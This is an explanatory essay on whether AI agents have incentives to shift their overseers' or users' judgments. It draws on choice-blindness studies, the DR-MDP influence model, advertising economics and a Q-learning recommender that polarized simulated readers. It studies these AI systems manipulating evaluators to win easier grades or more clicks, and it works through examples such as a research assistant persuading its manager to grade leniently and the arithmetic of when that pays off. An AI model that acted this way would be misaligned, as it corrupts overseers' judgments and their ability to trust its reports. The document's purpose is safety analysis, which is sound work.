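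Not all of these people were fooled. Forty percent showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward despite never objecting to it. Wu regards the difference as irrelevant, because a platform that records only clicks can't distinguish raters who noticed but said nothing from raters who were fooled. But in this experiment the swap came after the click, and ordinary rating work has no such step. The study shows how loosely raters hold their judgments, but it doesn't show that the labels they gave were wrong. More worrying for the labels, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when coin flips would agree half the time.

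Replacing human judges with language models doesn't solve the problem. Wu put fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, through a similar test. Nine of them almost always objected when the experimenter calmly attributed the wrong choice to them. But when the experimenter correctly recalled a model's choice, said the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider, the model usually gave in. The median rate was 91% among the thirteen models given this version of the test.

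### Objections, and judgments that resist

Similarity between the options doesn't explain the missed switches well. Johansson and colleagues used one set of similar faces and one set of dissimilar ones, and participants detected switches no more often in the dissimilar set. Grapefruit and cinnamon-apple are also quite different flavors.

A better objection is that little depends on which of two strangers a participant finds more attractive, and that participants might keep quiet about a swap to avoid embarrassing the experimenter. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions, and reports that many people miss the manipulation even when researchers take attention, engagement and social effects into account. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews confirmed participants had not simply been afraid to speak up. However,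 Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) report in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* evidence from pupil size and behavior that people detect some swaps covertly. Published detection rates therefore probably understate how much people notice, but a manager who notices and says nothing still leaves the false record in place.

Plott interpreted the whole literature differently, arguing that people discover their preferences through experience. On this account, their first answers to an unfamiliar question are confused, but with practice, feedback and real incentives they work out what they want. Laboratory experiments would therefore record people's judgments when they are least reliable.

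Some evidence supports him. James Cox and Grether reduced preference reversals in 1996 by having people price bets in markets, although Collins and James point out that this turns an individual decision into a group one. Ariely and colleagues add that bidders in that study adjusted their bids to the market price. The bidders may have been discovering their own preferences or copying other people's. In the auctions for unpleasant sounds, where everyone in a group had seen the same anchor, watching the others only helped the group agree on an arbitrary price.

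Plott and Ariely and colleagues both expect judgments to become stable with practice, but they explain this differently. In the experiment with three successive anchors, 55% of people offered 10 cents and 73% of those offered 90 cents at first said they would hear the sound again, a difference that could be chance. By the third sound, 41% accepted 10 cents and 82% accepted 90, because they now had a price in mind. Plott would say that they had found their real price, and Ariely and colleagues would say that they were sticking to an accidental one. Which explanation is right matters little to an agent trying to move its overseer, but it matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to defer to the overseer's settled judgment.

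This suggests that some of the manager's judgments are much safer than others. The manager can look up whether a cited article exists, and no anchor will change the answer. A manager who has graded hundreds of market summaries will probably notice if someone misstates the precedents. Judgments of clearly unacceptable reports, such as blank or off-topic ones, are also safe. The vulnerable judgments are those that the manager has never made before, can't check and won't have to make again, such as how much a new kind of forecast is worth or whether a subtle argument is convincing. As AI systems take on harder work, more of an overseer's judgments are likely to be of this kind.

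In experiments like these, a researcher changes people's judgments with a trick, but an AI has to use words. Wu cites *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper in *Science* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, for the finding that models can be substantially persuasive on politics after post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behavior. People have usually thought about their political opinions before, so the result is relevant to judgments that are fairly hard to change as well as to those that are easy to change.

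Even a few shifted judgments can matter if they are close calls. Wu trained reward models on a large set of human comparisons after reversing some of the labels. With 10% of labels reversed at random, one model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, which a developer would be unlikely to notice. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, reversing the clearest comparisons left most of what the models had learned intact, while reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. An agent that swayed its overseers only on close calls could therefore change what a reward model learns by much more than one would expect from the number of altered answers.

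## When it pays to change what people want

If overseers' judgments are easy to move, an agent can shape them. Premise 3 concerns what the agent gains by doing so, which depends on how much easier the new judgments are to satisfy, what the agent gives up to change them, and how many judgments come afterward. Carroll and colleagues, who told the stories of Alice and Bob, built a model for working out this gain.

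### A judge who can change

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function that scores each step and never changes. A *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, instead has a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each cognitive state $\theta$ the person could be in. Its transition rule covers the person as well as the world:

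$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

An action $a_t$ can therefore change the situation $s$, and it can also change the person who will score the agent's later actions.

Carroll and colleagues treat $R_\theta$ as the output of the best available reward-learning method, run on the person at that moment. Current methods can't separate values from moods or appetites, so they may infer a new reward function after someone eats breakfast. They could also fail to distinguish a manager who has stopped caring about sources from one who is just tired.

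In Bob's case, the recommender can also do nothing, and one step without conspiracy theories turns a converted Bob back. His scores depend on which Bob is judging:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Under real-time reward, leaving him alone for two steps earns 20 and exposing him both times earns 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and exposing him earns 100. Each further step adds 90 to the difference.

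### The payoff condition

Suppose an agent earns $g$ per evaluation from a person as they are now, and would earn $g'$ from the same person after a change. Bringing the change about takes $k$ evaluations, during which the agent earns a total of $F$. Over $H$ evaluations, it earns $Hg$ by leaving the person alone and $F + (H-k)g'$ by changing them. Changing the person pays when

$$(H-k)(g'-g) > kg - F.$$

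The left side is the gain per evaluation times the number of remaining evaluations. The right side is the reward the agent gives up while making the change. For Bob, the gain is 90 and the reward given up is 110, so the change is worthwhile if at least two evaluations remain.

Suppose the research assistant will write 52 weekly reports and gets an 8 for each careful one. It could instead spend the first four weeks writing essays about the value of speed. The manager gives each essay a 5 but afterward gives the assistant's quick reports an 8.5. The assistant loses $32 - 20 = 12$ points in the first four weeks and gains $0.5 \times 48 = 24$ over the rest, so it comes out ahead. Over 26 weeks it would gain only 11 points, and it would do better to write careful reports from the start.

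If the agent discounts later rewards by $\gamma$ and has no fixed end date, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the number of remaining evaluations for a change that takes one step. Converting Bob then increases the agent's total discounted reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.55, so even a fairly short-sighted agent can benefit.

The condition assumes that the change lasts and the gain stays constant. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the gain wears off. Influence yields a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, falling by 1 each step after that, while inaction yields 1 per step. Influence yields more total reward than inaction only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

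There is some evidence that the effects of AI persuasion can last long enough to matter. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This is the reverse of Bob's story, and it concerned beliefs rather than standards of judgment, but an effect that lasted through two months of weekly grades would be enough to benefit the assistant.

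### Influence compared with what?

People change their minds without any help from AI, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the *natural reward evolution*, which is how the person's reward function would have developed if the agent had always done nothing. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it leads to different probabilities for the sequence of cognitive states:

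$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person in this sense.

This definition is broader than that of the instrumental control incentives that researchers identify with causal influence diagrams, because it includes side effects. The manager's growing impatience with long documents would count if every optimal policy produced it, even though the assistant that writes short reports gains nothing from it. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because side effects on people can't be assumed harmless. However, an incentive in their sense is weaker evidence that an agent would look for another way to cause the same change if someone blocked the first.

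The baseline is hard to define in practice. A social media feed has to show something, so it isn't obvious what inaction would be. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. For the research assistant, inaction could mean that the manager gets no reports or that a human analyst writes them, and the manager's standards might develop differently in each case.

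### What happens over a long horizon

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the payoff condition for real-time reward. Their Theorem 1 covers a DR-MDP with finitely many states and actions, in which the result of each action is certain. The person has only two possible cognitive states, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, and starts in $\theta_0$. The agent can move them to $\theta_1$ only by taking a particular influence action in a situation it can reach, and the person can never go back.

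Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step over an unlimited future. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive $\epsilon$,

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_1) - \max_{\pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon,$$

where $s'$ is the situation just after the influence action and $\pi_0$ ranges over the policies that never influence the person. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, all optimal policies influence the person. The idea of the proof is that reaching and persuading the person costs a fixed amount, while the advantage of having done so grows with every step and eventually exceeds any fixed amount.

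The theorem requires the averages to differ. Suppose a person alternates between scores of 2 and 0 when left alone, but always gives 1 once changed. The averages are equal, and whether influence is worthwhile can depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even. The theorem also doesn't specify how long "sufficiently long" is. If a change loses 2 points and then gains a hundredth of a point a week, it takes almost four years to make up the loss.

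The least realistic assumption is that people never change back. Bob would change back without content that keeps him converted, but this doesn't undermine the argument because he now wants that content. A manager whose new opinion needed constant, unwelcome reinforcement would be a much less attractive target. Shortening the agent's planning horizon can remove the incentive to influence people, though some influence, such as clickbait, is rewarded within a single step.

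### Whose judgment should count?

Bob as he was would want the recommender never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob would want it always to show them, even if he later came to his senses. No policy is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have. A designer then has to choose whose judgment counts, and existing training methods make that choice implicitly:

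| Whose judgment counts | Similar existing practice | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each step (real-time reward) | Recommenders trained on clicks over long horizons | Converts him if there are at least three steps |
| The person at the end (final reward) | RLHF in which raters compare finished responses | Converts him even if there is only one step |
| The person at the start (initial reward) | Learning a user's preferences once, then training on long simulated conversations | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |

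An agent benefits from influence most easily under final reward, because the person's original preferences don't count against the change. The converted Bob scores his own conversion at 100, though he would have scored it at −100 beforehand. A manager who grades the year's work in December, after a year of being persuaded, is in the same position.

These correspondences are approximate, and the same method can match different objectives depending on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, rating a finished response resembles final reward. If each reply is a step, standard RLHF optimizes only one step ahead. Collecting a thumbs-up after every chatbot reply and training on whole conversations would be closer to real-time reward. RLHF raters are often not the users, so the direct incentive is to influence the raters. A reward model trained on many raters also mixes their different states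 of mind, which makes it harder to say whose judgment it represents.

### Loyalty to the first judgment

Scoring an agent by people's initial judgment can give it reason to stop them from changing, even though a later change of mind can't raise the score. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. Trained on those preferences, it may encourage the same patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. They call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again later may not help, because by then the chatbot has kept him from changing.

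In their variation on the video game *Overcooked*, a robot and a person cook together. The person at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but doing a task makes them enjoy it more. If they pick up an onion, they may come to like handling onions and deliver fewer dishes. A robot that evaluates future outcomes by the person's initial preferences therefore has a reason to block them from the onions.

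Using initial reward can also move people away from the judgment it is meant to protect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, and by his present standard it should. But once he is a poet, he hates it and would score each further step of that life at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved. It has no direct incentive to change Derek's preferences, but they change as a side effect of his becoming a poet.

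Tomašev and colleagues model lock-in across a population and find that it can arise without any incentive at all. Each user has values $V$, and the user's assistant keeps a running estimate $M$ of them. The assistant updates its estimate at a rate $\lambda$, while its advice pulls the user toward that estimate with strength $\alpha$. Experience pulls the user with strength $w$ toward $E$, the values that suit current conditions. Leaving out friends and random exploration, the equations are

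$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t),$$
$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t).$$

If conditions drift at a steady speed $v$, the user eventually trails behind them by $\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$. With no pull from the assistant, the lag is $v/w$. If the pull $\alpha$ is twice the assistant's learning rate $\lambda$, the lag is three times as large. The assistant then matches a slightly out-of-date version of its user. The user may not notice, because in this model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both have fallen behind. How far this applies to real assistants depends mostly on $\alpha$, which is an assumption of the model, not a measured value.

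In some cases the initial judgment may deserve loyalty because the person's underlying wishes never changed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer the goals of someone still learning how to pursue them. The person's behavior changes while the reward function behind it stays fixed, as when a manager switches to shorter reports after discovering that nobody reads the long ones. The paper proves guarantees for some learning algorithms and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Its observer only watches, whereas an assistant that also writes the reports would have to work out whether the manager had learned something or whether its reports had changed what the manager wanted.

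### Are the numbers rigged?

Bob's story depends on the numbers chosen. If the converted Bob scored everything at −100, converting him would never be worthwhile. If Bob hated the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would arguably score the first exposure low enough to prevent it, which over 1,000 steps would take a score below −89,900. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on countering each other forever. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. They add that summing the scores of different selves assumes that the selves all use the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

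These are good reasons to doubt that the recommender *should* convert Bob, but they give little reason to doubt that a system trained on real-time reward would do so, because such a system adds up his clicks whether or not his preferences have changed.

Real feedback also limits how strongly people can object. If a manager grades out of ten, the worst grade a persuasive report can get is zero, which loses the assistant 8 points. If persuasion then earns it one extra point a week, it recovers the loss in eight weeks. The manager can penalize the assistant more by no longer using it. With 51 weeks left, a one-in-five chance of that would lose the assistant about 82 points on average, more than the 51 it could gain by persuasion. So the examples probably overstate the incentive where people can notice the influence and stop using the assistant, and understate it where they can't.

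An agent can gain from influence even when the person objects to it both before and after, if the change makes the person score more generously. In another of the paper's examples, the person at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after the change scores them at 25 and 20. Inaction is better by either standard, but real-time reward favors influence at every step except the last, because 20 is more than 5. An assistant could benefit in the same way by convincing its manager to give most reports a 9, without changing which reports the manager thinks are better.

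### The same mathematics for welcome changes

Carroll and colleagues also give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the recommender, yet no rule based only on the scores and transitions can treat them differently. Diana's case isn't entirely clear either, since she may be entitled to spend the evening on the couch.

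An incentive to change people is therefore not evidence that the change is bad for them. But the incentive does favor some changes over others, because the payoff condition depends on $g' - g$. Suppose the assistant could teach its manager to spot weak evidence, and the manager would then rate its reports 7 instead of 8. The gain is negative, so teaching is not worthwhile for the assistant at any horizon. It could be worthwhile if the lesson also made the manager more appreciative. Real-time reward doesn't select for harmful influence as such, but it does select against influence that makes the judge more demanding, which includes a good deal of education.

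The scores alone don't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying an induced preference isn't the same as flourishing. It considers instead whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their goals. By this standard, Diana's trainer is acceptable if she can switch it off, and Bob's recommender is suspect if his feed no longer shows him anything that might change his mind back.

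Kanwal and Tran build some of this information into the model. They represent a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, so the model distinguishes a manager who learns that a journal is unreliable from one who stops caring about reliability. They also separate the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how the system frames options, which designers are responsible for. But the system has to infer both beliefs and preferences from behavior, and the two managers may behave alike. Kanwal and Tran then limit which changes a policy may cause. One limit is that the person should not end up rejecting the way things went. Alice is content with her fast food, so her case would satisfy it.

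### If easy judges are rare

Carroll and colleagues offer their examples as proof that these failures can occur, and don't estimate how often they do. They also assume that the agent knows how people change. Most changes of mind may make an overseer no easier to please, and a real agent would have to find the exceptions. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed attempt leaves the overseer as they were, the condition becomes

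$$p\,(H-k)(g'-g) > kg - F.$$

Suppose again that a persuasive first report loses 2 points and gains 1 point a week if it works. It is worthwhile over 52 weeks if it succeeds more than about 4% of the time, but over ten weeks it has to succeed more than 22% of the time. So if persuasion rarely works, the incentive is considerably weaker over short horizons and much less so over long ones. A system that serves a million people can also test methods on a few thousand of them and use what works on everyone else, so the loss from the search is very small when averaged over everyone.

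The room for improvement may matter more than rarity. An assistant whose careful reports already score 9.8 out of 10 can gain at most 0.2 points a week from an easier judge, while one that scores 4 because the work is beyond its ability could gain 6. The incentive is therefore strongest on tasks the agent can't yet do well by the overseer's current standards. Many of those tasks are also new to the overseer, whose judgments of them are the easiest to change.

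## Demand creation in markets

Companies faced the research assistant's choice long before AI systems existed. A firm can make what people already want, or it can persuade them to want its existing products. Economists have debated the second option for about a century and have measured how well it works.

### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists of the 1950s mostly took people's wants as given and judged production by how well it satisfied them. In "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith objected that in a rich country production creates many of the wants it satisfies. This *dependence effect* works passively, when people see what their neighbors have bought, and actively, through advertising.

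Galbraith imagined a man who wakes each morning to demons that fill him with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. If the demons arrive on their own, finding him shirts is a service. If he cultivates the demons himself, and each shirt stirs them to greater effort, he might do better with fewer demons. Another of his images, closer to an influence incentive, is a humanitarian who collects money for more hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking over pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full.

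Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in 1961, in an essay reprinted in the Mises Institute's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that people learn almost all their wants from others, with the probable exceptions of food, shelter and sex, but denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. He argued that Galbraith's reasoning would imply that all art has little value, since nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately teach children to like literature.

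Hayek is right that a want's origin doesn't determine its worth. Galbraith partly anticipated this, since he allowed that wants could have frivolous or even immoral origins and objected only when the process of satisfying wants creates them. But novels also create the wants they satisfy.

Galbraith's argument is still useful for interpreting sales. Strong sales normally suggest that a firm is helping its customers, who wanted something and now have it. If the firm also created the want, sales no longer show that customers are better off than they would have been with neither the want nor the product. A reader of Jane Austen probably is better off, and Galbraith's man whose wants come from demons probably isn't, but both keep buying. For the same reason, a high grade from a manager whom the assistant has persuaded is weak evidence that the assistant did good work.

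Hayek also made the factual claim that no producer can deliberately determine what particular consumers want. Each producer tries, but so do its rivals, and the consumer can still choose among them. He thought even a consumer who heard from only one producer would be influenced much more by the example of other people. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if producers could determine wants. His reassurance therefore depends on facts about markets that may not hold for an AI agent and its overseer.

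Both men thought people are open to influence when they don't yet know what they want. Galbraith thought advertising works only on people so far from physical need that they don't already know what they want. Hayek wrote that where people lack firm habits, they learn what they want by looking at their neighbors and at displays of goods. This matches the laboratory experiments on prices and choices, in which unfamiliar judgments were the easiest to change.

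### Does advertising change tastes?

Economists disagree about how advertising affects the people who see it. In his survey *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, Bagwell (2003) describes three views.

On the persuasive view, which dominated the first half of the twentieth century, advertising changes tastes. It makes customers loyal to a brand and less sensitive to its price, so prices rise and newcomers find it harder to enter the market. On the informative view, which economists at Chicago developed in the 1960s, people learn from advertising what exists and what it costs. They can then compare products more easily, so prices tend to fall. *Advertising, the matchmaker* (Anand and Shachar, 2011) found that an informative advertisement for a television show can make a person less likely to watch it, presumably because some people learn that the show isn't for them.

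On the third view, people's underlying preferences stay fixed and advertising complements the product. It grew partly out of work by Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, who proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. In their theory, people don't want market goods for their own sake. They use them to produce what they really want, such as prestige. If $x$ is the amount of a good and $A$ is its advertising, a household gets

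$$Z = g(A)\,x$$

units of prestige, and each unit effectively costs $p/g(A)$, where $p$ is the price of the good. Suppose a \$600 necklace brings one unit of prestige. If advertising raises that to 1.5 units, the effective price falls to \$400, and people buy more necklaces though their taste for prestige is the same. Alternatively, the jeweler can raise the price to \$900 without making prestige any more expensive.

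George Stigler and Gary Becker added that households may be mistaken about how much they are getting. Their theory therefore treats many changes of taste as changes of belief, including false belief. That can help with diagnosis because an overseer can check a belief, but a false belief and a changed preference can produce the same grades. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that nobody can prove their thesis directly and defend it by how much behavior it explains.

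*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) treats advertisements as something people consume. In a blog post on the paper, the economist John Quiggin (2006) draws a test from this idea. Buyers will pay for advertising that improves the product for them, but someone has to pay them to watch advertising that makes them worse off. Most television advertising fails the test, because people watch it only to get the programs. Quiggin notes that an advertisement can also raise demand by making people discontented with what they already own.

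A company could try the same test on its research assistant by asking it to send any essay on the value of speed separately from the weekly report. If the manager never opens the essays, they were probably getting attention only because they came with the report. The test isn't enough on its own, because many people would happily open a flattering message.

### Old tastes or new ones

If advertising changes tastes, economists have to decide whether to judge customers' benefit by their tastes before or after the advertising. Carroll and colleagues face the same choice between a person's initial and final reward functions. In 1928 the economist Dorothea Braithwaite used the tastes people had before the advertising. By that standard, Bagwell explains, a monopolist's advertising can benefit customers only if the price also falls.

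Dixit and Norman found in *Advertising and Welfare* (1978) that the market produces too much taste-changing advertising, even when one judges by the *new* tastes and counts the seller's profits as a benefit.

An example shows how this can happen. A monopolist makes a drink for \$2 a bottle and sells it to one customer, who buys $10 - p$ bottles a month at price $p$. The most profitable price is \$6, at which she buys four bottles and the seller makes \$16. An advertising campaign would raise her demand to $14 - p$. The best price would then be \$8, she would buy six bottles, and the seller would make \$36. Before anyone pays for the campaign, its monthly effects are:

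| | Seller | Customer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her old tastes | +\$20 | −\$14 | +\$6 |
| By her new tastes | +\$20 | −\$6 | +\$14 |

The seller would pay up to \$20 a month for the campaign, but even by her new tastes it is worth only \$14 to the two of them. A campaign that costs \$17 is therefore profitable and wasteful. The customer loses even by her new tastes because she now pays \$2 more for each of the four bottles she would have bought anyway. (The total is positive by her old tastes only because a monopolist sells too little to begin with.)

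Carl Shapiro (1980) replied that the general result fails when there is more than one customer. Advertising can then shift goods toward the people who end up valuing them most, a gain that Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman's analysis ignores. The objection matters in markets with many customers, such as soft drinks, but has little force when an agent answers to a single overseer. The overseer doesn't pay money, but the agent can put less work into each report if the overseer is easier to please. The overseer could then end up worse off even by the standards the agent taught them.

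### How much demand advertising moves

The best broad evidence comes from *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021). It covers 288 established brands sold in American grocery stores and drugstores, using sales records from more than 12,000 stores between 2010 and 2014.

Advertising's effect on sales is hard to measure because firms advertise more where and when they expect to sell more, so the two would rise together even if the advertising did nothing. Bradley Shapiro and colleagues addressed this problem by using the way firms buy television time. Firms buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, often in bulk, and buy the rest according to which slots are available or cheap in each local market. The exact week and place an advertisement runs are therefore partly accidental. The researchers compared sales within the same store, after removing seasonal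 patterns and national trends and controlling for prices. As a check, they compared counties on either side of the borders between television markets and got nearly identical results.

An advertisement can work for weeks after it runs, so they related sales to an advertising *stock*

$$A_t = \sum_{\tau = t-52}^{t} 0.9^{\,t-\tau}\, a_\tau,$$

where $a_\tau$ is the advertising in week $\tau$. The effect of each advertisement thus fades by 10% a week. That rate is an assumption, but estimating it from the data gave broadly similar averages.

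An advertising *elasticity* is the percentage change in present and future sales from 1% more advertising. The median estimate was 0.014 and the mean 0.023, so for a typical brand 10% more advertising raises sales by about 0.14%. Two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 7% were significantly negative. Earlier surveys of published studies had reported averages above 0.15. Randomized experiments from the 1980s, in which different households saw different amounts of advertising, had found 0.05 for established products.

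These small numbers have large consequences for profit. Let $m$ be the profit margin, $\varepsilon$ the elasticity, and $a$ the share of sales revenue that a firm spends on advertising. Another dollar of advertising brings in $m\varepsilon/a$ dollars of profit, so it pays only if

$$m\varepsilon > a.$$

The median brand in the study had yearly sales of \$341 million and spent \$10.5 million, or about 3% of sales, on television advertising. With a 30% margin and an advertising elasticity of 0.014, another dollar of advertising returns about 14 cents. With the older elasticity of 0.15, it would appear to return almost \$1.50. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that advertising in a typical week loses money for more than 80% of brands if advertising in all other weeks stays the same. The whole schedule is more profitable than no advertising for only a third of brands. They suggest that managers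 may have relied on the older, inflated estimates, or may fear for their careers if advertising turns out not to work.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms can make people want whatever the firms choose. But the study covers familiar brands of products such as soft drinks, so its results may not apply to new products, and Galbraith's argument was mostly about new wants. Someone who has drunk cola for thirty years has the kind of settled habit that both Galbraith and Hayek thought was hard to change. The study also measures sales of a single brand, so it can't show whether people bought more of that kind of product.

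### Brand names in Victorian Britain

The rise of large-scale advertising shows how a firm can gain from a want it has created. It grew in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, after railroads and the telegraph had opened national markets. Manufacturers could then cut costs through mass production, but, as Bagwell explains, only if demand grew to match. Since they already had the capacity to supply more goods, they had to find people to want them.

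In 1950, Nicholas Kaldor described how manufacturers in Britain created demand for their brands. Shops had bought their goods through wholesalers, who had considerable power over manufacturers. Manufacturers began advertising brand names directly to the public, and customers learned to ask for those brands, which allowed manufacturers to bypass the wholesalers. Manufacturing became more concentrated, with low production costs and high selling costs.

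Kaldor acknowledged that his study was informal and couldn't settle whether the public gained. These customers had presumably bought similar goods before, so the advertising mainly created a preference for a name. That was enough to weaken the middlemen between the factory and the buyer. An AI assistant that employees asked for by name would have a similar advantage over the department that chooses the company's software.

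### When creating demand beats meeting it

The inequality $m\varepsilon > a$ captures two of the conditions, cheap persuasion and a good margin. Repeat purchases matter because a seller pays for persuasion once and earns the money back over time. If an advertisement's effect fades by 10% a week, its total effect on a product that people buy every week is about ten times its effect in the first week.

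The seller also has to keep the demand it creates, which is easier when competition is weak. If several firms sell similar products, they share the new customers. They still advertise, though, and Stigler and Becker show that a firm that can set its product apart may gain more from advertising in a more competitive market. But much of this advertising only moves customers between brands. In a model by the economist Massimo Motta, banning advertising can even raise total consumption, because the products then seem more alike and prices fall.

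Finally, creating demand is easier when buyers can't judge quality. Some early economists thought a well-known name guaranteed quality, since a firm wouldn't spend money advertising a bad product. Braithwaite was skeptical, because buyers can be poor judges and may stay with an inferior product. A firm has to improve its product if customers quickly notice poor quality, but otherwise it can spend the money on its image.

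### An overseer is not a mass market

Several of these conditions hold more strongly for an AI agent than for a brand. The research assistant can put its persuasion in the report it is already writing, which its manager has to read, so it doesn't have to buy airtime. Instead of spending money, it gives up any grades that the persuasion loses it. Purchases repeat every week, and as the work gets harder the manager can check less of it. The counterpart of the profit margin is how much more generously a persuaded manager would grade, which the payoff condition already covers.

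The biggest difference is that Hayek's consumer hears from many producers, each promoting something different, while a manager may get every report from one assistant. The company could add a second assistant from another developer, whose careful reports would remind the manager what careful reports look like. A second copy of the same model would help much less, because it would probably influence the manager in the same direction. Hayek trusted the example of other people even more than competition, but their example also protects the manager less if colleagues in every other department use the same assistant.

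Reputation and law also give weaker protection. The threat of replacement deters an assistant only if someone is likely to notice the persuasion. Laws against false advertising mainly cover what firms tell the public, and regulators will seldom see an internal report.

An assistant with a single judge can tailor its arguments to a person whose decisions it has followed for a year, which no television advertisement can do, but it has very little data to learn from. Suppose persuasion raises the average grade by half a point, and grades otherwise vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 1.5. An 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold would require about 144 grades from before it and 144 from after, or more than five years of reports. If most consumer brands misjudge their own advertising even with data from thousands of stores, an assistant that learned only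 from its own manager would probably do no better. A model that its developer trains on the ratings of millions of people has far more data.

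## What trained recommenders and language models have done to users and raters

Premise 4 of the argument is that training or planning is strong enough, and looks far enough ahead, for an agent to discover that it can get more reward by changing its overseer's judgments. Researchers have tested this by training recommenders and language models on feedback and then examining where the reward came from. In each case it matters whether the system exploited a judgment people already had or changed that judgment, because only changing it requires foresight.

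### A recommender that polarized its readers

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender on simulated news readers. It showed each reader 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. The probability of a click depended on the source. A "strong left" reader, for example, started out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others.

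Seeing a post from the opposing side also makes readers more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a cap of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on a 2018 finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

A recommender can gain from this for the same reason that Bob's recommender gains from converting him. If nothing changed, the strong-left reader would click on an average of 12 out of 30 left-wing posts. If the recommender showed 10 right-wing posts first, it would get only one click from them, but it would get more clicks in total if the reader then clicked on more than 55% of the 20 left-wing posts that followed.

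Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning. It had no model of readers' opinions, only counts of the posts it had shown from each source and the clicks they had received. It learned a three-phase strategy. For about the first quarter of the posts, it showed left-wing readers mostly left-wing and centrist material, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing readers got the reverse. Centrists, whose tastes the recommender could not usefully change, mostly got what they already liked. The strategy also appeared with readers the recommender had not encountered in training, including an "extremely left" one who began with a 50% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 5% chance of clicking on others.

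The recommender changed its readers' judgments, because the same left-wing post was more likely to get a click after the second phase than before it. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose testing for this by comparing the learned policy with the one that the same training would have produced if posts had no effect on readers' tastes. In that case, a recommender would gain nothing by devoting a quarter of its posts to material the reader disliked.

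The polarizing strategy gained little over a crude alternative, which showed random posts for the first third and then stuck with the most-clicked source. Training runs still repeatedly arrived at the polarizing strategy, so training can find a way to influence users even when the gain is small, at least in a problem this simple. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. Commercial recommenders use neural networks, which have no such guarantee, and their clicks are much noisier. The experiment therefore does not rule out the Effective Altruism Forum post's objection to Russell's claim, which was that any such gain would disappear in the noise.

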